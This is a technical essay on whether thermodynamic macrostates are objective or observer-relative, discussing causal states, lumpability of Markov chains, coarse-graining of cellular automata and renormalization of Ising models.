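Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, defend the objectivity of thermodynamics against Maxwell as well as Jaynes. Maxwell thought that heat differs from work only for beings of our size, who can direct the motion of a piston but not that of single molecules. Robertson and Prunkl answer that quantum mechanics distinguishes the two without reference to us. A change in a system's average energy is work if it comes from a change in the external conditions that determine the system's energy levels, and heat if it comes from the system's interaction with its environment. Maxwell also thought that the second law might fail for anyone skilful enough to handle molecules one at a time. People can now do that, but they still can't build an engine that exceeds the theoretical maximum efficiency.

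The gas-mixing case is harder for Robertson and Prunkl, because Alice, who can separate the gases, assigns a different entropy from Bob, who can't. They compare this with special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on the time in any given frame. Likewise, Alice and Bob can agree that her equipment would extract 3.5 kJ and his would extract nothing. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that thermodynamics is objective but not fundamental.

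This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that macrostates are arbitrary. But it still makes them observer-relative, since the entropy isn't settled until someone lists the available operations. The comparison with relativity is also imperfect, because no reference frame contains more information than another, while Alice's description contains more than Bob's. She can recover his description by ignoring the difference between the two gases, but he can't recover hers. So these descriptions can be ranked by detail. But the most detailed possible description is the microstate, for which Boltzmann's entropy is always zero, so we can't settle the matter by choosing that one.

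The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, in their 2012 book *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, treat the observer as one more physical system. When a thermometer is in contact with a gas, only some combinations of their microstates are possible. If each height of the mercury can occur only with its own set of gas microstates, those sets are macrostates of the gas relative to the thermometer. Different instruments can produce different macrostates. But Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in *On the emergence of macrostates*, quote Hemmo and Shenker as saying that this relativity is "an objective fact about the physical correlations" between the observer and the world.

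*How macrostates come about?*, by the same three philosophers, works out when two observers share macrostates. Suppose a system has three microstates. One instrument gives the same reading for the first two and a different one for the third, while another separates the first from the other two. Each instrument has its own macrostates, and the two share no informative grouping. But if two instruments each track the system and their readings always match, they must share a set of macrostates. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree in this way, and Gömöri and colleagues attribute the agreement to a property of the gas, its temperature.

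Hemmo and Shenker also distinguish the groups of microstates that people can tell apart from the groups that obey regularities. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas whether or not anyone measures them. Gömöri and colleagues imagine a world where the law holds but no physical process would let anyone measure temperature. Our instruments happen to respond to the same groups that appear in the law, and this depends on us as well as on the gas.

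This is the best argument in the debate that the gas itself contributes something to the choice of macrostates. Most ways of sorting microstates obey no simple law, so regularity rules them out, but more than one way remains. The mixture of A1 and A2 obeys the ideal gas law for Bob, and for Alice each component also obeys it separately, with its own pressure.

Some parts of thermodynamics don't depend on the grouping. Wallace separates two versions of the second law. The first, that entropy never decreases, is relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. The second, Lord Kelvin's, is that no indefinitely repeatable process can turn heat from a single source into work, and it holds for every agent. Alice's pistons don't violate it, even if Bob thinks they are a perpetual motion machine, because they produce no more work once the two kinds of argon have mixed,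 and separating the gases again takes at least the 3.5 kJ that mixing them supplied. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* similarly reports that the work a process seems to yield, and even whether it looks reversible, can change with the precision of the instruments, while the laws connecting such quantities keep the same form at every precision. These results make thermodynamics more objective, but they don't privilege any partition, because a law that holds under every partition can't single one out.

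### Causal states

In a paper written in 2003 and published in *Foundations of Physics* in 2024, Shalizi and Moore try to separate what the observer contributes to macrostates from what the gas contributes. They use computational mechanics, a theory of how to find the smallest model that predicts a series of observations as well as possible. They claim that their procedure for refining an observer's variables ends at the unique coarsest partition that fits what we can observe and evolves as a Markov process, meaning that its past doesn't improve predictions made from its present state.

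A device with three microstates, a, b and c, illustrates the theory. From either a or c, it goes to a or b with equal probability, and from b it always goes to c. We see only a display, which shows 0 in state a and 1 in states b and c, so the 1s always come in pairs. After the first 1 of a pair, another 1 is certain, but after the second, 0 and 1 are equally likely. To predict the next reading as well as possible, we therefore have to remember whether we have seen an odd number of 1s since the last 0.

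Computational mechanics groups together pasts that give the same predictions. Two pasts h and h′ belong to the same causal state if and only if

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′),

where "future" means the whole series of later readings and not just the next one. The device has two causal states. One contains the pasts that end in an odd number of 1s, and the other contains the rest. Shalizi and Moore's result then follows in a few steps.

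1. Causal states lose no predictive information, because they merge only pasts whose predictions are identical.
2. A grouping that merged pasts with different predictions would lose some. So any other grouping that predicts equally well must divide the causal states further, which makes the causal states the unique coarsest grouping of this kind (setting aside pasts that have zero probability).
3. The present causal state and the next reading together determine the next causal state, so older readings add nothing. The causal states therefore form a Markov process.
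4. Each past picks out the microstates that the system could be in after producing those readings. An odd number of 1s puts the device in b, and any other past puts it in a or c. The grouping of pasts thus becomes a partition of the microstates, {a, c} and {b}.

For a gas that obeys deterministic and reversible laws, each microstate has exactly one past, so the last step always gives a partition.

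The display groups c with b but not a, whereas the causal states group c with a but not b. The causal states therefore don't refine the groups we observe, although Shalizi and Moore's introduction describes good macrostates as doing so. Their construction keeps what we need to predict later readings, and this need not include the present reading.

They discuss physical examples in which the causal states are the same as the observed groups, finer, or coarser. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature already define causal states. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it has been in before, so an observer who records only the present field has to split the observed groups, and can do so by also measuring the magnetisation. In certain liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends, so an observer who recorded which way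 each rod pointed would gain no predictive information and should merge the two directions.

The investigator's choice of starting variables is subjective, but the rest of the theory is objective, because the dynamics of the microstates alone determine whether the investigator must split the initial groups, merge them or leave them alone. Shalizi and Moore describe the outcome as "objective explanations of subjective quantities".

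### Better instruments and other observers

Macrostates don't seem to be facts about the gas alone, because the entropy of a gas depends on which observables we use to calculate it. *On the convergence of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) simulates 200 particles in a triangular box, and each observable added to the calculation, from one up to four, lowers the entropy. If the gas alone determined the right macrostates, better instruments should bring us closer to them and then stop making a difference. Shalizi and Moore's procedure doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. If an observer could measure the exact microstate of a gas, each microstate would be its own causal state, so the procedure would return the finest possible partition.

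Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by their predictive efficiency, the fraction of the information in the present state that helps to predict the future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon whose internal energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of these are still informative a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them are informative even a nanosecond later. They say that a coarser description emerges from a finer one when its predictive efficiency is higher.

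This comparison doesn't involve anyone's interests, and it shows that energy is an unusually good variable. But we can't find the privileged partition by looking for the highest efficiency. For example, whether the number of molecules in a sealed box of argon is odd or even never changes. Almost nobody has any use for this variable, but it has an efficiency of 1 because its current value predicts its future values perfectly.

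The uniqueness result also does not extend to observers who start from different variables. *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) gives the extreme case of an agent who puts every microstate in a single group. This agent will judge every system to be in equilibrium, since nothing the agent tracks ever changes. Shalizi and Moore dismiss this grouping because it captures nothing important about the system, but their procedure would select it for an observer with no instruments.

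The two kinds of argon are a more realistic test. Suppose Bob records pressure, volume and temperature. A1 and A2 affect these in exactly the same way, so he would never have a reason to distinguish them from his records. By Shalizi and Moore's standard, he already has the right macrostates for his variables, even though they don't account for 3.5 kJ of available work. Once someone brings a whifnium piston, two boxes that look the same to Bob can behave differently, because one yields work and the other doesn't, and he has to refine his partition. So the right macrostates depend on what people do to the gas as well as on what they measure. Shalizi and Moore's theorem takes the dynamics as given and doesn't cover the dependence on what people do.

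The observer-relative view therefore accounts for most of what happens in thermodynamics, but not for how widely temperature is useful. Shalizi and Moore point out that temperature is a good macrovariable for almost everything, including systems with completely different microscopic physics, and say that as far as they know nobody can explain why. People may measure temperature so often because they can feel it and own thermometers, but that wouldn't explain why it predicts so well in so many systems that have little else in common.

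## Which coarse-grainings obey laws of their own?

If a system's dynamics are known, we can test a coarse-graining for the kind of regularity found in the ideal gas law by checking whether it is closed. A coarse-graining is closed, or lumpable, if the current macrostate determines the probabilities of the next macrostate, whichever microstate the system is in. The test depends only on the transition matrix, not on what an observer can see or wants to know.

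### Two routes to the next macrostate

Take any two groups A and B, which may be the same group, and any two microstates i and j in A. The coarse-graining is closed if, in every such case,

Σ P(i → k) = Σ P(j → k), where both sums run over the microstates k in B.

In other words, all the microstates in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. There are then two equivalent ways to get from the present microstate to the probabilities of the next macrostate:

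```
microstate now  --- evolve --->  microstate next
      |                                |
    group                            group
      |                                |
      v                                v
macrostate now  --- evolve --->  macrostate next
```

We can let the system evolve and then group the result, or group first and then apply a law stated only in terms of macrostates. The two methods give the same result for every microstate only if the coarse-graining is closed. With a closed coarse-graining, we also don't need to choose weights for the microstates in a group.

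In the eight-state chain, states 1 to 7 have identical rows in the transition matrix, so any partition that leaves state 8 on its own is closed. There are 877 of these, one for each way to partition seven states. If state 8 shares a group with another state and there is a second group, the partition isn't closed, because the other state can reach the second group and state 8 can't. The only other closed partition is therefore the one that merges all eight states. In total, 878 of the 4,140 partitions are closed, or about 21%.

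Few systems have so many partitions that pass. If we chose the transition probabilities at random, two microstates would almost never match exactly, so only the finest and coarsest partitions would pass. The finest always passes because each of its groups contains a single microstate, and the coarsest because its only macrostate always leads to itself. Liu and Zhang likewise point out that collapsing everything into one state satisfies tests of consistency between levels.

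Closure therefore rules out most groupings but gives no basis for choosing among the rest. In the chain, the split down the middle and the split into odd and even numbers aren't closed. The split into {1–7} and {8} is closed, but so are the full list of eight states and the split into {1, 2}, {3–7} and {8}.

A grouping can fail to obey a law of its own even when the microscopic dynamics are perfectly predictable. Lynch (2023), in *Coarse graining via adjoint functors*, imagines four coins and a light that is on only when all four show the same side. At each step, someone turns over the first coin. If the light is on, it will go off. If it is off, it may come on or stay off, depending on the coins, so its present state alone does not follow a law. But an observer who also remembers the previous reading can predict the light perfectly: if it has just gone off, it will come back on, and if it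 has been off twice in a row, it will stay off for good.

### Three kinds of closure

When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the electrons in its circuits. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask which natural systems also have levels that don't depend on the details beneath them. They allow a macroscopic process to use its history, as the observer of the light does, and they define three kinds of closure.

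- A process has informational closure if knowing the microscopic past doesn't improve predictions of the macroscopic future for someone who already knows the macroscopic past.
- It has causal closure if every microscopic difference that affects the macroscopic future also shows up at the macroscopic level. To check this, we sort microscopic pasts by the macroscopic futures they predict, do the same with macroscopic pasts, and see whether the two sets of groups match one to one.
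- It has computational closure if we can get its causal states (groups of pasts that make the same predictions) by merging the causal states of the microscopic process. Someone who had the best theory of the microscopic process could then derive the best theory of the macroscopic one by merging states.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. A test of prediction can therefore replace a test of causation, but the equivalence also makes their causal closure a fairly weak notion. Even a variable that is pure noise is causally closed, because nothing in the microscopic past helps to predict it. They also warn that the results apply to interventions only if the microscopic description leaves nothing out.

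If the macrostate depends only on the present microstate, both of these properties imply computational closure. The reverse doesn't hold, as a four-state chain shows. The chain moves from state 1 or 3 to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 or 4 to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The sequence has a single causal state, which we can get by merging all four states, so the coarse-graining is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the microstate can predict the next letter with certainty.

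The coin-toss law also depends on how the chain starts. If it starts in state 1, the next letter is certain to be A. A chain is weakly lumpable if the grouped process follows a memoryless law for at least one starting distribution, and strongly lumpable if it follows the same memoryless law for every starting distribution. Only strong lumpability, the condition in the square above, depends on the dynamics alone, since weak lumpability can also depend on how somebody prepared the system.

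A clear physical example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick one of n molecules at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. A microstate lists which chamber each molecule is in, and the macrostate is the number z of molecules in the first chamber. This number falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and otherwise stays the same. With 40 molecules, 30 of them in the first chamber, and q = 1/2, the probabilities are 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%, whichever 30 molecules they are. The 41 macrostates therefore follow an exact law of their own, although there are about 1.1 trillion microstates. Someone who wants to control z only needs to choose how many molecules to move from each chamber, not which ones.

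The total count has a law of its own because we are equally likely to pick any molecule. If we picked large molecules more often than small ones, the total would no longer have such a law, and the dynamics would force an observer to count the two sizes separately.

But many other groupings of the same gas are closed too. The position of molecule 7 is closed, since it changes with probability q/n wherever the other molecules are. For any subset of the molecules, the number in the first chamber is also closed, and 40 molecules have about 1.1 trillion subsets. The closure test doesn't give us a reason to prefer the total over these. Physicists use the total because pressure gauges respond to it and because nobody can keep track of molecule 7.

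Rosas and colleagues shorten such lists by treating two closed groupings as the same computation if their causal states are equivalent. They propose that the distinct computations, arranged from finest to coarsest, show how a system is organised. This works well for the eight-state chain. All 877 partitions that keep state 8 in a group of its own have the same two causal states, one for {1–7} and one for {8}, so the 878 closed partitions reduce to two computations, one of which is trivial. The method doesn't help with the Ehrenfest gas, because each microstate gives different probabilities for the future, so the trillion counts remain distinct.

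### Grouping the cells of an automaton

Chains and gases with simple rules are easy cases. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for closure in the 256 elementary cellular automata to find out how common it is in systems with more complicated behaviour. Each automaton is a row of black and white cells. At every step, a cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

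The method has four steps.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns a single symbol to each of the 2ᴺ patterns a block can have.
3. Run the automaton for N steps and then project, and compare this with projecting first and running some simpler automaton for one step.
4. Accept the projection only if the two results match exactly for every starting row.

For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two colours except the two that make everything one colour. A block of four has 65,534 such projections. In a second search they allowed more symbols, starting by merging two block patterns and then making only the further merges that closure required.

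They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later checked every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 rules, and left open whether any exist for larger blocks.

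This success rate is much higher than we would expect by chance. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a projection onto two colours. A block of two cells has four patterns, so each rule behaves at this scale like an automaton with four colours. Among four-colour automata chosen at random, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid projection about once in 16 million attempts. They suggest that the difference arises because the same short rule generates everything at the larger scale, but they couldn't prove it.

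Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. If we record only how many cars are in each block of two cells, the result is a three-symbol automaton with its own exact law for how traffic jams move and dissolve. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if we record only whether each block of three cells is entirely black, the result follows rule 128, under which black regions steadily shrink.

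Rule 110 is a harder test because it can carry out any computation, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it in two ways. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 patterns, which left an automaton with 63 symbols. With blocks of twelve, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 patterns. They also reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so it can appear only in the starting row. If we call a block with that pattern black and every other block white, all the blocks are white from the first step onwards. This description is exactly closed, but it predicts only that the pattern won't come back.

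The figure of 240 therefore overstates how many of these automata have interesting laws at a higher level. Many of the coarse-grainings that Song and Grochow added also reduce an automaton to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255, and they work in the same way. When Israeli and Goldenfeld sampled automata with more colours, the share with at least one such impossible pattern approached 100% as the blocks grew. With large enough blocks, nearly every automaton therefore passes the closure test, but in a way that is almost uninformative.

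Israeli and Goldenfeld also distinguish two kinds of detail that a closed coarse-graining can discard. In the 63-symbol version of rule 110, the merged patterns lead to the same behaviour in the long run, so the differences between them are redundant in the system itself. When rule 146 is reduced to rule 128, however, changing one cell can alter the microscopic pattern over an ever larger region without affecting the coarse description. They call this second kind of detail "subjective" because it is redundant only to someone who has already decided to track black blocks.

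They answer "it is both" to the question of whether the system or the scientist chooses the macroscopic description. The system determines which projections are valid, and we choose among them according to our interests. Their results support this, but they considered only blocks of neighbouring cells, so they had already excluded other groupings before testing any against the automaton's dynamics.

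### When closure is only approximate

Exact closure is too strict for bodies, economies or the weather. A small change to the eight-state chain shows why. Suppose that state 7 now moves to state 8 with probability 1%, and otherwise goes to one of states 1 to 7 as before. State 7 no longer behaves exactly like states 1 to 6, so a partition is closed only if 7 and 8 are each in a group of their own or all eight states are merged. The number of closed partitions falls from 878 to 204, and {1–7}, {8} is no longer among them, although most people would still say that it describes the chain well.

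Liu and Zhang's general framework for emergence has a measure of how far a grouping falls short, which they call the closure defect:

defect = the largest value, over all x in a class A, of d(group(evolve(x)), law(group(x))).

Here x is a microstate or a distribution over microstates, and d is a distance between macroscopic results. The formula gives the largest distance between the results of the two routes around the square. A grouping is approximately closed if its defect is no greater than some tolerance. To apply this test, we must first choose the distance, the class A, the tolerance and the set of macroscopic laws to consider. Liu and Zhang use the defect to check a macroscopic model. This check is needed because a grouping can do well on another measure, such as effective information, and still have a defect.

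In the leaky chain, a macroscopic law for {1–7}, {8} needs only one number, the probability of moving from the first group to the second. The table compares three candidates. The last column is for a chain that is equally likely to start in any of states 1 to 7. The true chance that such a chain is still in that group after 1,000 steps is about 24%.

| Probability of leaving {1–7} at each step | Largest error after one step (percentage points) | Predicted chance of still being in {1–7} after 1,000 steps |
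|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1/700 | 0.86 | 24% |
| 1/200 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

The law with the smallest one-step defect, 1/200, predicts poorly over 1,000 steps because it gives every state the same leaving rate, a compromise between the rate for state 7 and the rate for the other six. The chain is in state 7 only a seventh of the time, so the correct long-run rate is 1/700. If we left state 7 out of the class A, the law that the chain never leaves would have no one-step defect. Exact closure over one step guarantees exact closure over any number of steps, but small defects can add up, so we also have to choose a time horizon.

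These choices affect the law more than the grouping. Let d be the largest difference in the probability of any one group, and give each partition the law that fits it best. The same 204 partitions pass as in the exact test at any tolerance below half a percentage point, and exactly the original 878 pass at any tolerance from half a point to seven points. Two people whose tolerances differ by a factor of ten could therefore still accept the same groupings. The partition {1–7}, {8} with the rate 1/700 is never off by more than 0.9 points over any number of steps, so a longer horizon is no reason to abandon it.

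Wolpert and colleagues replace the tolerance with a trade-off between accuracy and the computation and measurement a description requires. Their method doesn't require closure, although they expect good descriptions will often come close to it. In the leaky chain, {1–6}, {7}, {8} is exactly closed and {1–7}, {8} is not. Whether the third macrostate is worth having depends on how much an error of up to 0.9 points matters compared with the extra computation and measurement needed to track another state. If computing became cheaper, the better choice could change even if the chain stayed the same.

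The weights on future moments set the time horizon. Wolpert and colleagues suggest, for example, weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step, which suits someone who doesn't know how long they will run the model. The best coarse-graining also depends on what someone wants to predict. In one of Wolpert and colleagues' examples, a partition between two gases slides slowly along a cylinder at a known speed. Someone who wants to predict the temperature and pressure of both gases from known starting values needs to track only the partition's position, which would be almost useless for predicting the path of a particular molecule. They also note that Israeli and Goldenfeld's method has no such outside measure of accuracy, so any valid coarse-graining counts as informative. This keeps the observer out of the test, but it is also why reducing rule 110 to rule 0 counts as a success.

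How much the choice of tolerance and horizon matters depends on the system. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities, with much weaker links between them. If all the links within communities have one weight and all those between them have another, the walker's community is exactly closed. If the weights are slightly uneven, it is no longer exactly closed, but the walker usually visits many places in a community before leaving, so its exact starting point soon stops mattering. A wide range of tolerances and horizons will then favour grouping places by community. If the links had every strength from very weak to very strong, there would be no clear gap between fast and slow movements, and different tolerances and horizons could favour different groupings.

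## Does renormalization show that some variables matter whoever is looking?

Physicists developed renormalization for systems that have no clear gap between small-scale and large-scale behaviour. They average out the smallest details, describe what remains in the same terms as before, and repeat, rather than looking for one good level of description. At each step they track how the parameters change. Some shrink toward zero and others grow, and whether a parameter shrinks or grows seems to depend on the system and not on anyone's interests.

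### Removing every second spin

We can work out one case exactly. Take a long chain of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). This is the one-dimensional version of the Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet. Each spin interacts only with its neighbours, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …).

The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, in suitable units. If K = 1, two neighbours point the same way 88% of the time.

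*Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) derives a description of the spins that remain when we stop tracking every second spin.

1. Spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃. Adding up the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃)).
2. This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree.
3. If s₁ and s₃ were neighbours in a chain with coupling K′, the weights for agreeing and disagreeing would be in the ratio exp(2K′).
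4. The two ratios have to match, so exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate physics course, gives the result in this form. It is equivalent to

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

The remaining spins therefore form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. In the original chain, neighbours have a correlation of tanh K, and each further link multiplies the correlation by tanh K. Spins that were two places apart are now neighbours, so the correlation between neighbours is now tanh² K.

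Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, and soon it is almost zero. At K = 0 each spin points up or down at random, independently of the others, and removing more spins changes nothing. This makes K = 0 a fixed point, a set of parameter values that renormalization leaves unchanged. The chain has only one other fixed point, K = ∞, which corresponds to absolute zero, where all the spins point the same way. Any chain above absolute zero ends up at K = 0, so Singh and Singh conclude that it has no phase transition, meaning no temperature at which it suddenly becomes magnetic.

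Removing spins is a coarse-graining, since it groups together all the microstates that match on the spins we keep. The spins here are in equilibrium, so we ask whether the probabilities of the macrostates have the same simple form as those of the microstates, whereas closure, as in the Ehrenfest gas, concerns how a system changes over time. Often the form isn't the same. On a square grid each spin has four neighbours, and removing the spin leaves a factor of 2 cosh 4K if the neighbours all agree, 2 cosh 2K if one differs from the other three, and 2 if they split evenly. A single coupling between neighbours can't reproduce these factors. We also need a coupling across diagonals and one that involves four spins at once, and removing spins again adds more couplings. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) lists this proliferation of interactions as a typical problem with the method.

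### Why a fluid and a magnet behave alike

Magnets in two or three dimensions can have a critical temperature. Above it, the spins as a whole favour neither direction, and below it most of them line up. Near the critical temperature, the magnet contains patches of aligned spins of many sizes, and the correlation length, roughly the size of the largest patches, becomes very large. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes the same structure in a fluid near its critical point, with droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside droplets of vapour.

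Removing every second spin doubles the spacing between spins, so it halves the correlation length measured in spacings. Only a system whose correlation length is zero or infinite can look the same afterwards. An idealised, endless magnet at its critical temperature has an infinite correlation length, and a suitable form of renormalization takes it to its own fixed point.

A parameter is relevant if a small departure from the fixed point grows with each step, and irrelevant if it shrinks. For a simple magnet, the relevant parameters are the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any external magnetic field. The strength of diagonal interactions relative to those between neighbours is irrelevant. Two magnets that differ only in irrelevant parameters approach the same fixed point, so they behave alike at large scales.

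Physicists call this agreement between systems with different microscopic details universality. Water has its critical point at 647 K and carbon dioxide at 304 K. But when the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted density against temperature for eight fluids in 1945, measuring both as fractions of their critical values, all eight fell on the same curve. Near the critical point, the density difference between liquid and vapour is proportional to εᵝ, where ε is the fractional distance from the critical temperature and β is a critical exponent. The magnetisation of a magnet follows the same formula.

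Batterman gives values of β from 1971: 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, which agree within the experimental error of the time. With either value, moving ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces the quantity by slightly more than half. For the two-dimensional Ising model, β is 1/8, and the same move reduces the magnetisation by only a quarter. The physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that the exponents depend only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state. If he is right, and we gradually changed the interactions in nickel into those in iron, we would have to rescale the variables, but the formulas would keep their form.

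### Many schemes, the same exponents

Physicists can coarse-grain a magnet in many ways. One is to remove some of the spins, and another is the majority rule, which replaces each block of spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) points out that no single scheme works for every system. In one dimension, removing every second spin leaves only interactions between neighbours, while the majority rule creates longer-range ones. In two dimensions, removing spins does not lead to a fixed point for the critical magnet, but numerical evidence suggests that the majority rule does. So a physicist who used an unsuitable scheme could miss the fixed point, even though the magnet has a critical temperature.

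The location of the fixed point also varies among the schemes that work. A fixed point is a list of couplings between the new variables, and a different rule for making those variables gives a different list. The critical temperature of a particular magnet doesn't depend on the scheme, but it differs from one material to another. Critical exponents are unusual because they depend neither on the scheme nor on most details of the material.

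The chain shows how this can happen. If we keep every bth spin instead of every second one, the formula becomes tanh K′ = tanhᵇ K. Let t = exp(−2K), which is small near absolute zero. For small t, one step multiplies t by about b and divides the correlation length by b, so the correlation length is proportional to 1/t. Keeping every tenth spin instead of every second one makes t change more in each step, but the exponent stays the same.

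Singh and Singh give another example, a chain whose couplings alternate between K₁ and K₂. If we remove two spins out of every three, we get another alternating chain and can look for fixed points. If we remove every second spin, we get a uniform chain with a single coupling K′, where tanh K′ = tanh K₁ tanh K₂. Both methods give the same free energy, the quantity from which physicists calculate the chain's thermodynamic properties.

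We can judge a scheme by what it discards as well as by the exponents it gives. If giving the right exponents were all that made a scheme "sound", the result would mean little. Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, treats the choice of scheme as a case-by-case question, but sets a general standard for an ideal one, which is that each block must keep all of its mutual information with the rest of the system. This is equivalent to being able to undo the step, for that particular state, by an operation on the new block alone. Many different schemes can meet the standard, and for many systems no known scheme meets it exactly.

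Grouping a magnet's spins into blocks of four or blocks of nine partitions the same microstates differently, and neither partition is the correct one. If both lead to the same critical exponents, those exponents are a fact about the magnet. Renormalization therefore supports the idea of privileged numbers and parameters better than the idea of a privileged coarse-graining.

### Distance, locality and a taste for the large scale

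Suppose we remove the right-hand half of the chain instead of every second spin. We lose just as many spins, but K doesn't change, because summing over a spin at the end of the chain multiplies every weight by the same number, 2 cosh K. The coupling fell from 1 to 0.11 only because we kept spins that were further and further apart. A parameter is relevant or irrelevant with respect to a particular way of discarding detail, and physicists discard detail to study behavior at long distances.

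Distance itself seems to come from the system. If someone gave us records of the spins in a shuffled order, we could recover their places in the chain, because the correlation between two spins d places apart is tanhᵈ K. Locality, the fact that spins interact directly only with nearby spins, is also physical. A scientist who grouped spins at random would get complicated interactions among the new variables, whatever their interests.

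The interest in long distances does depend on the observer. Hard disks store data in the magnetisation of tiny regions, so an engineer recovering a file needs the direction of each one, and the average magnetisation of the whole disk is useless. But creatures billions of atoms wide usually interact with magnets at large scales, and they will agree about which parameters matter there even if they have different senses and goals. Relevance is still relative to a scale, which makes it observer-relative in a mild way.

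### Keeping what is informative about distant surroundings

If the choice of scheme depends on a physicist's intuition, the observer may have a larger role than the choice of scale suggests. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, replace the intuition with a rule. Divide the system into a block V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. Then choose the new variable H, computed from the block, that maximises the mutual information

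I(H; E).

The method leaves out the buffer because spins next to the block share a lot of short-range information with it, which would outweigh the information about distant regions.

They ran the search with neural networks, using samples of the system's microstates but no information about which variables physicists use. The first test was the two-dimensional Ising model. When they allowed one new two-valued variable for each block of four spins, training gave all four spins equal weight, which is the majority rule. When they allowed four new variables, each one followed a different spin, as it should when nothing has to be discarded.

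The second, harder test used the dimer model, in which each dimer covers two neighbouring sites of a grid and the dimers must cover every site exactly once. The variables that describe this model at large scales behave like the components of an electric field and don't look like dimers. Physicists had found them through a mathematical mapping, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method recovered them from blocks of eight by eight sites. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of strongly linked spins to the system. These formed a conspicuous pattern, but each pair was independent of everything else in the system, including the dimers, and the trained network gave the added spins no weight.

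Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the rule up to four times to Ising magnets of 128 by 128 spins. Magnets that started below the critical temperature became more ordered at each step, and those above it became less ordered. From this they located the critical temperature to within 1%. They estimated the correlation length exponent at 1.0 ± 0.15, and its exact value is 1.

Lenggenhager and colleagues explain why the rule tends to produce simple descriptions. They prove that the range of the interactions doesn't increase if the new variable keeps all of the block's information about the environment, though usually it can't. Someone also has to choose the size of the blocks and the number and type of the new variables, and these choices affect the result. For pairs of spins in a chain, the best single two-valued variable copies one of the spins. The two spins can sum to −2, 0 or 2, and a two-valued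 variable can't record all three, so the majority rule has to break ties at random. At K = 0.1, copying one spin keeps about half of the pair's information about distant spins, while the majority rule keeps about 30%. But for blocks of four spins in two dimensions, the majority rule does better than copying.

In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020), Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues connect the rule to relevance in the physicist's sense. They allow a trade-off between how much information a variable keeps about the block and how much it gives about the environment. When the penalty for keeping information is very high, the best variable keeps none. As the penalty falls, the best variable starts to track one feature of the block, then a second, and so on. They show that, with a wide buffer, the first feature corresponds to the most relevant quantity in renormalization.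 In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, this is the magnetisation.

This result comes close to deriving a macroscopic variable from the system alone, and Gordon and colleagues write that "the system itself defines relevance". They also write that relevant features exist only relative to a task. The two statements are compatible because once we accept the task, which here is to predict distant surroundings, the magnet determines which features come first. Keeping information that is available at a distance is also one of the ideas behind natural latents, hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent of each other.

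Later work removes some of the inputs. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the rule to irregular arrangements, where blocks can differ and each needs its own best variable. The investigator still sets the number of bits each variable can hold.

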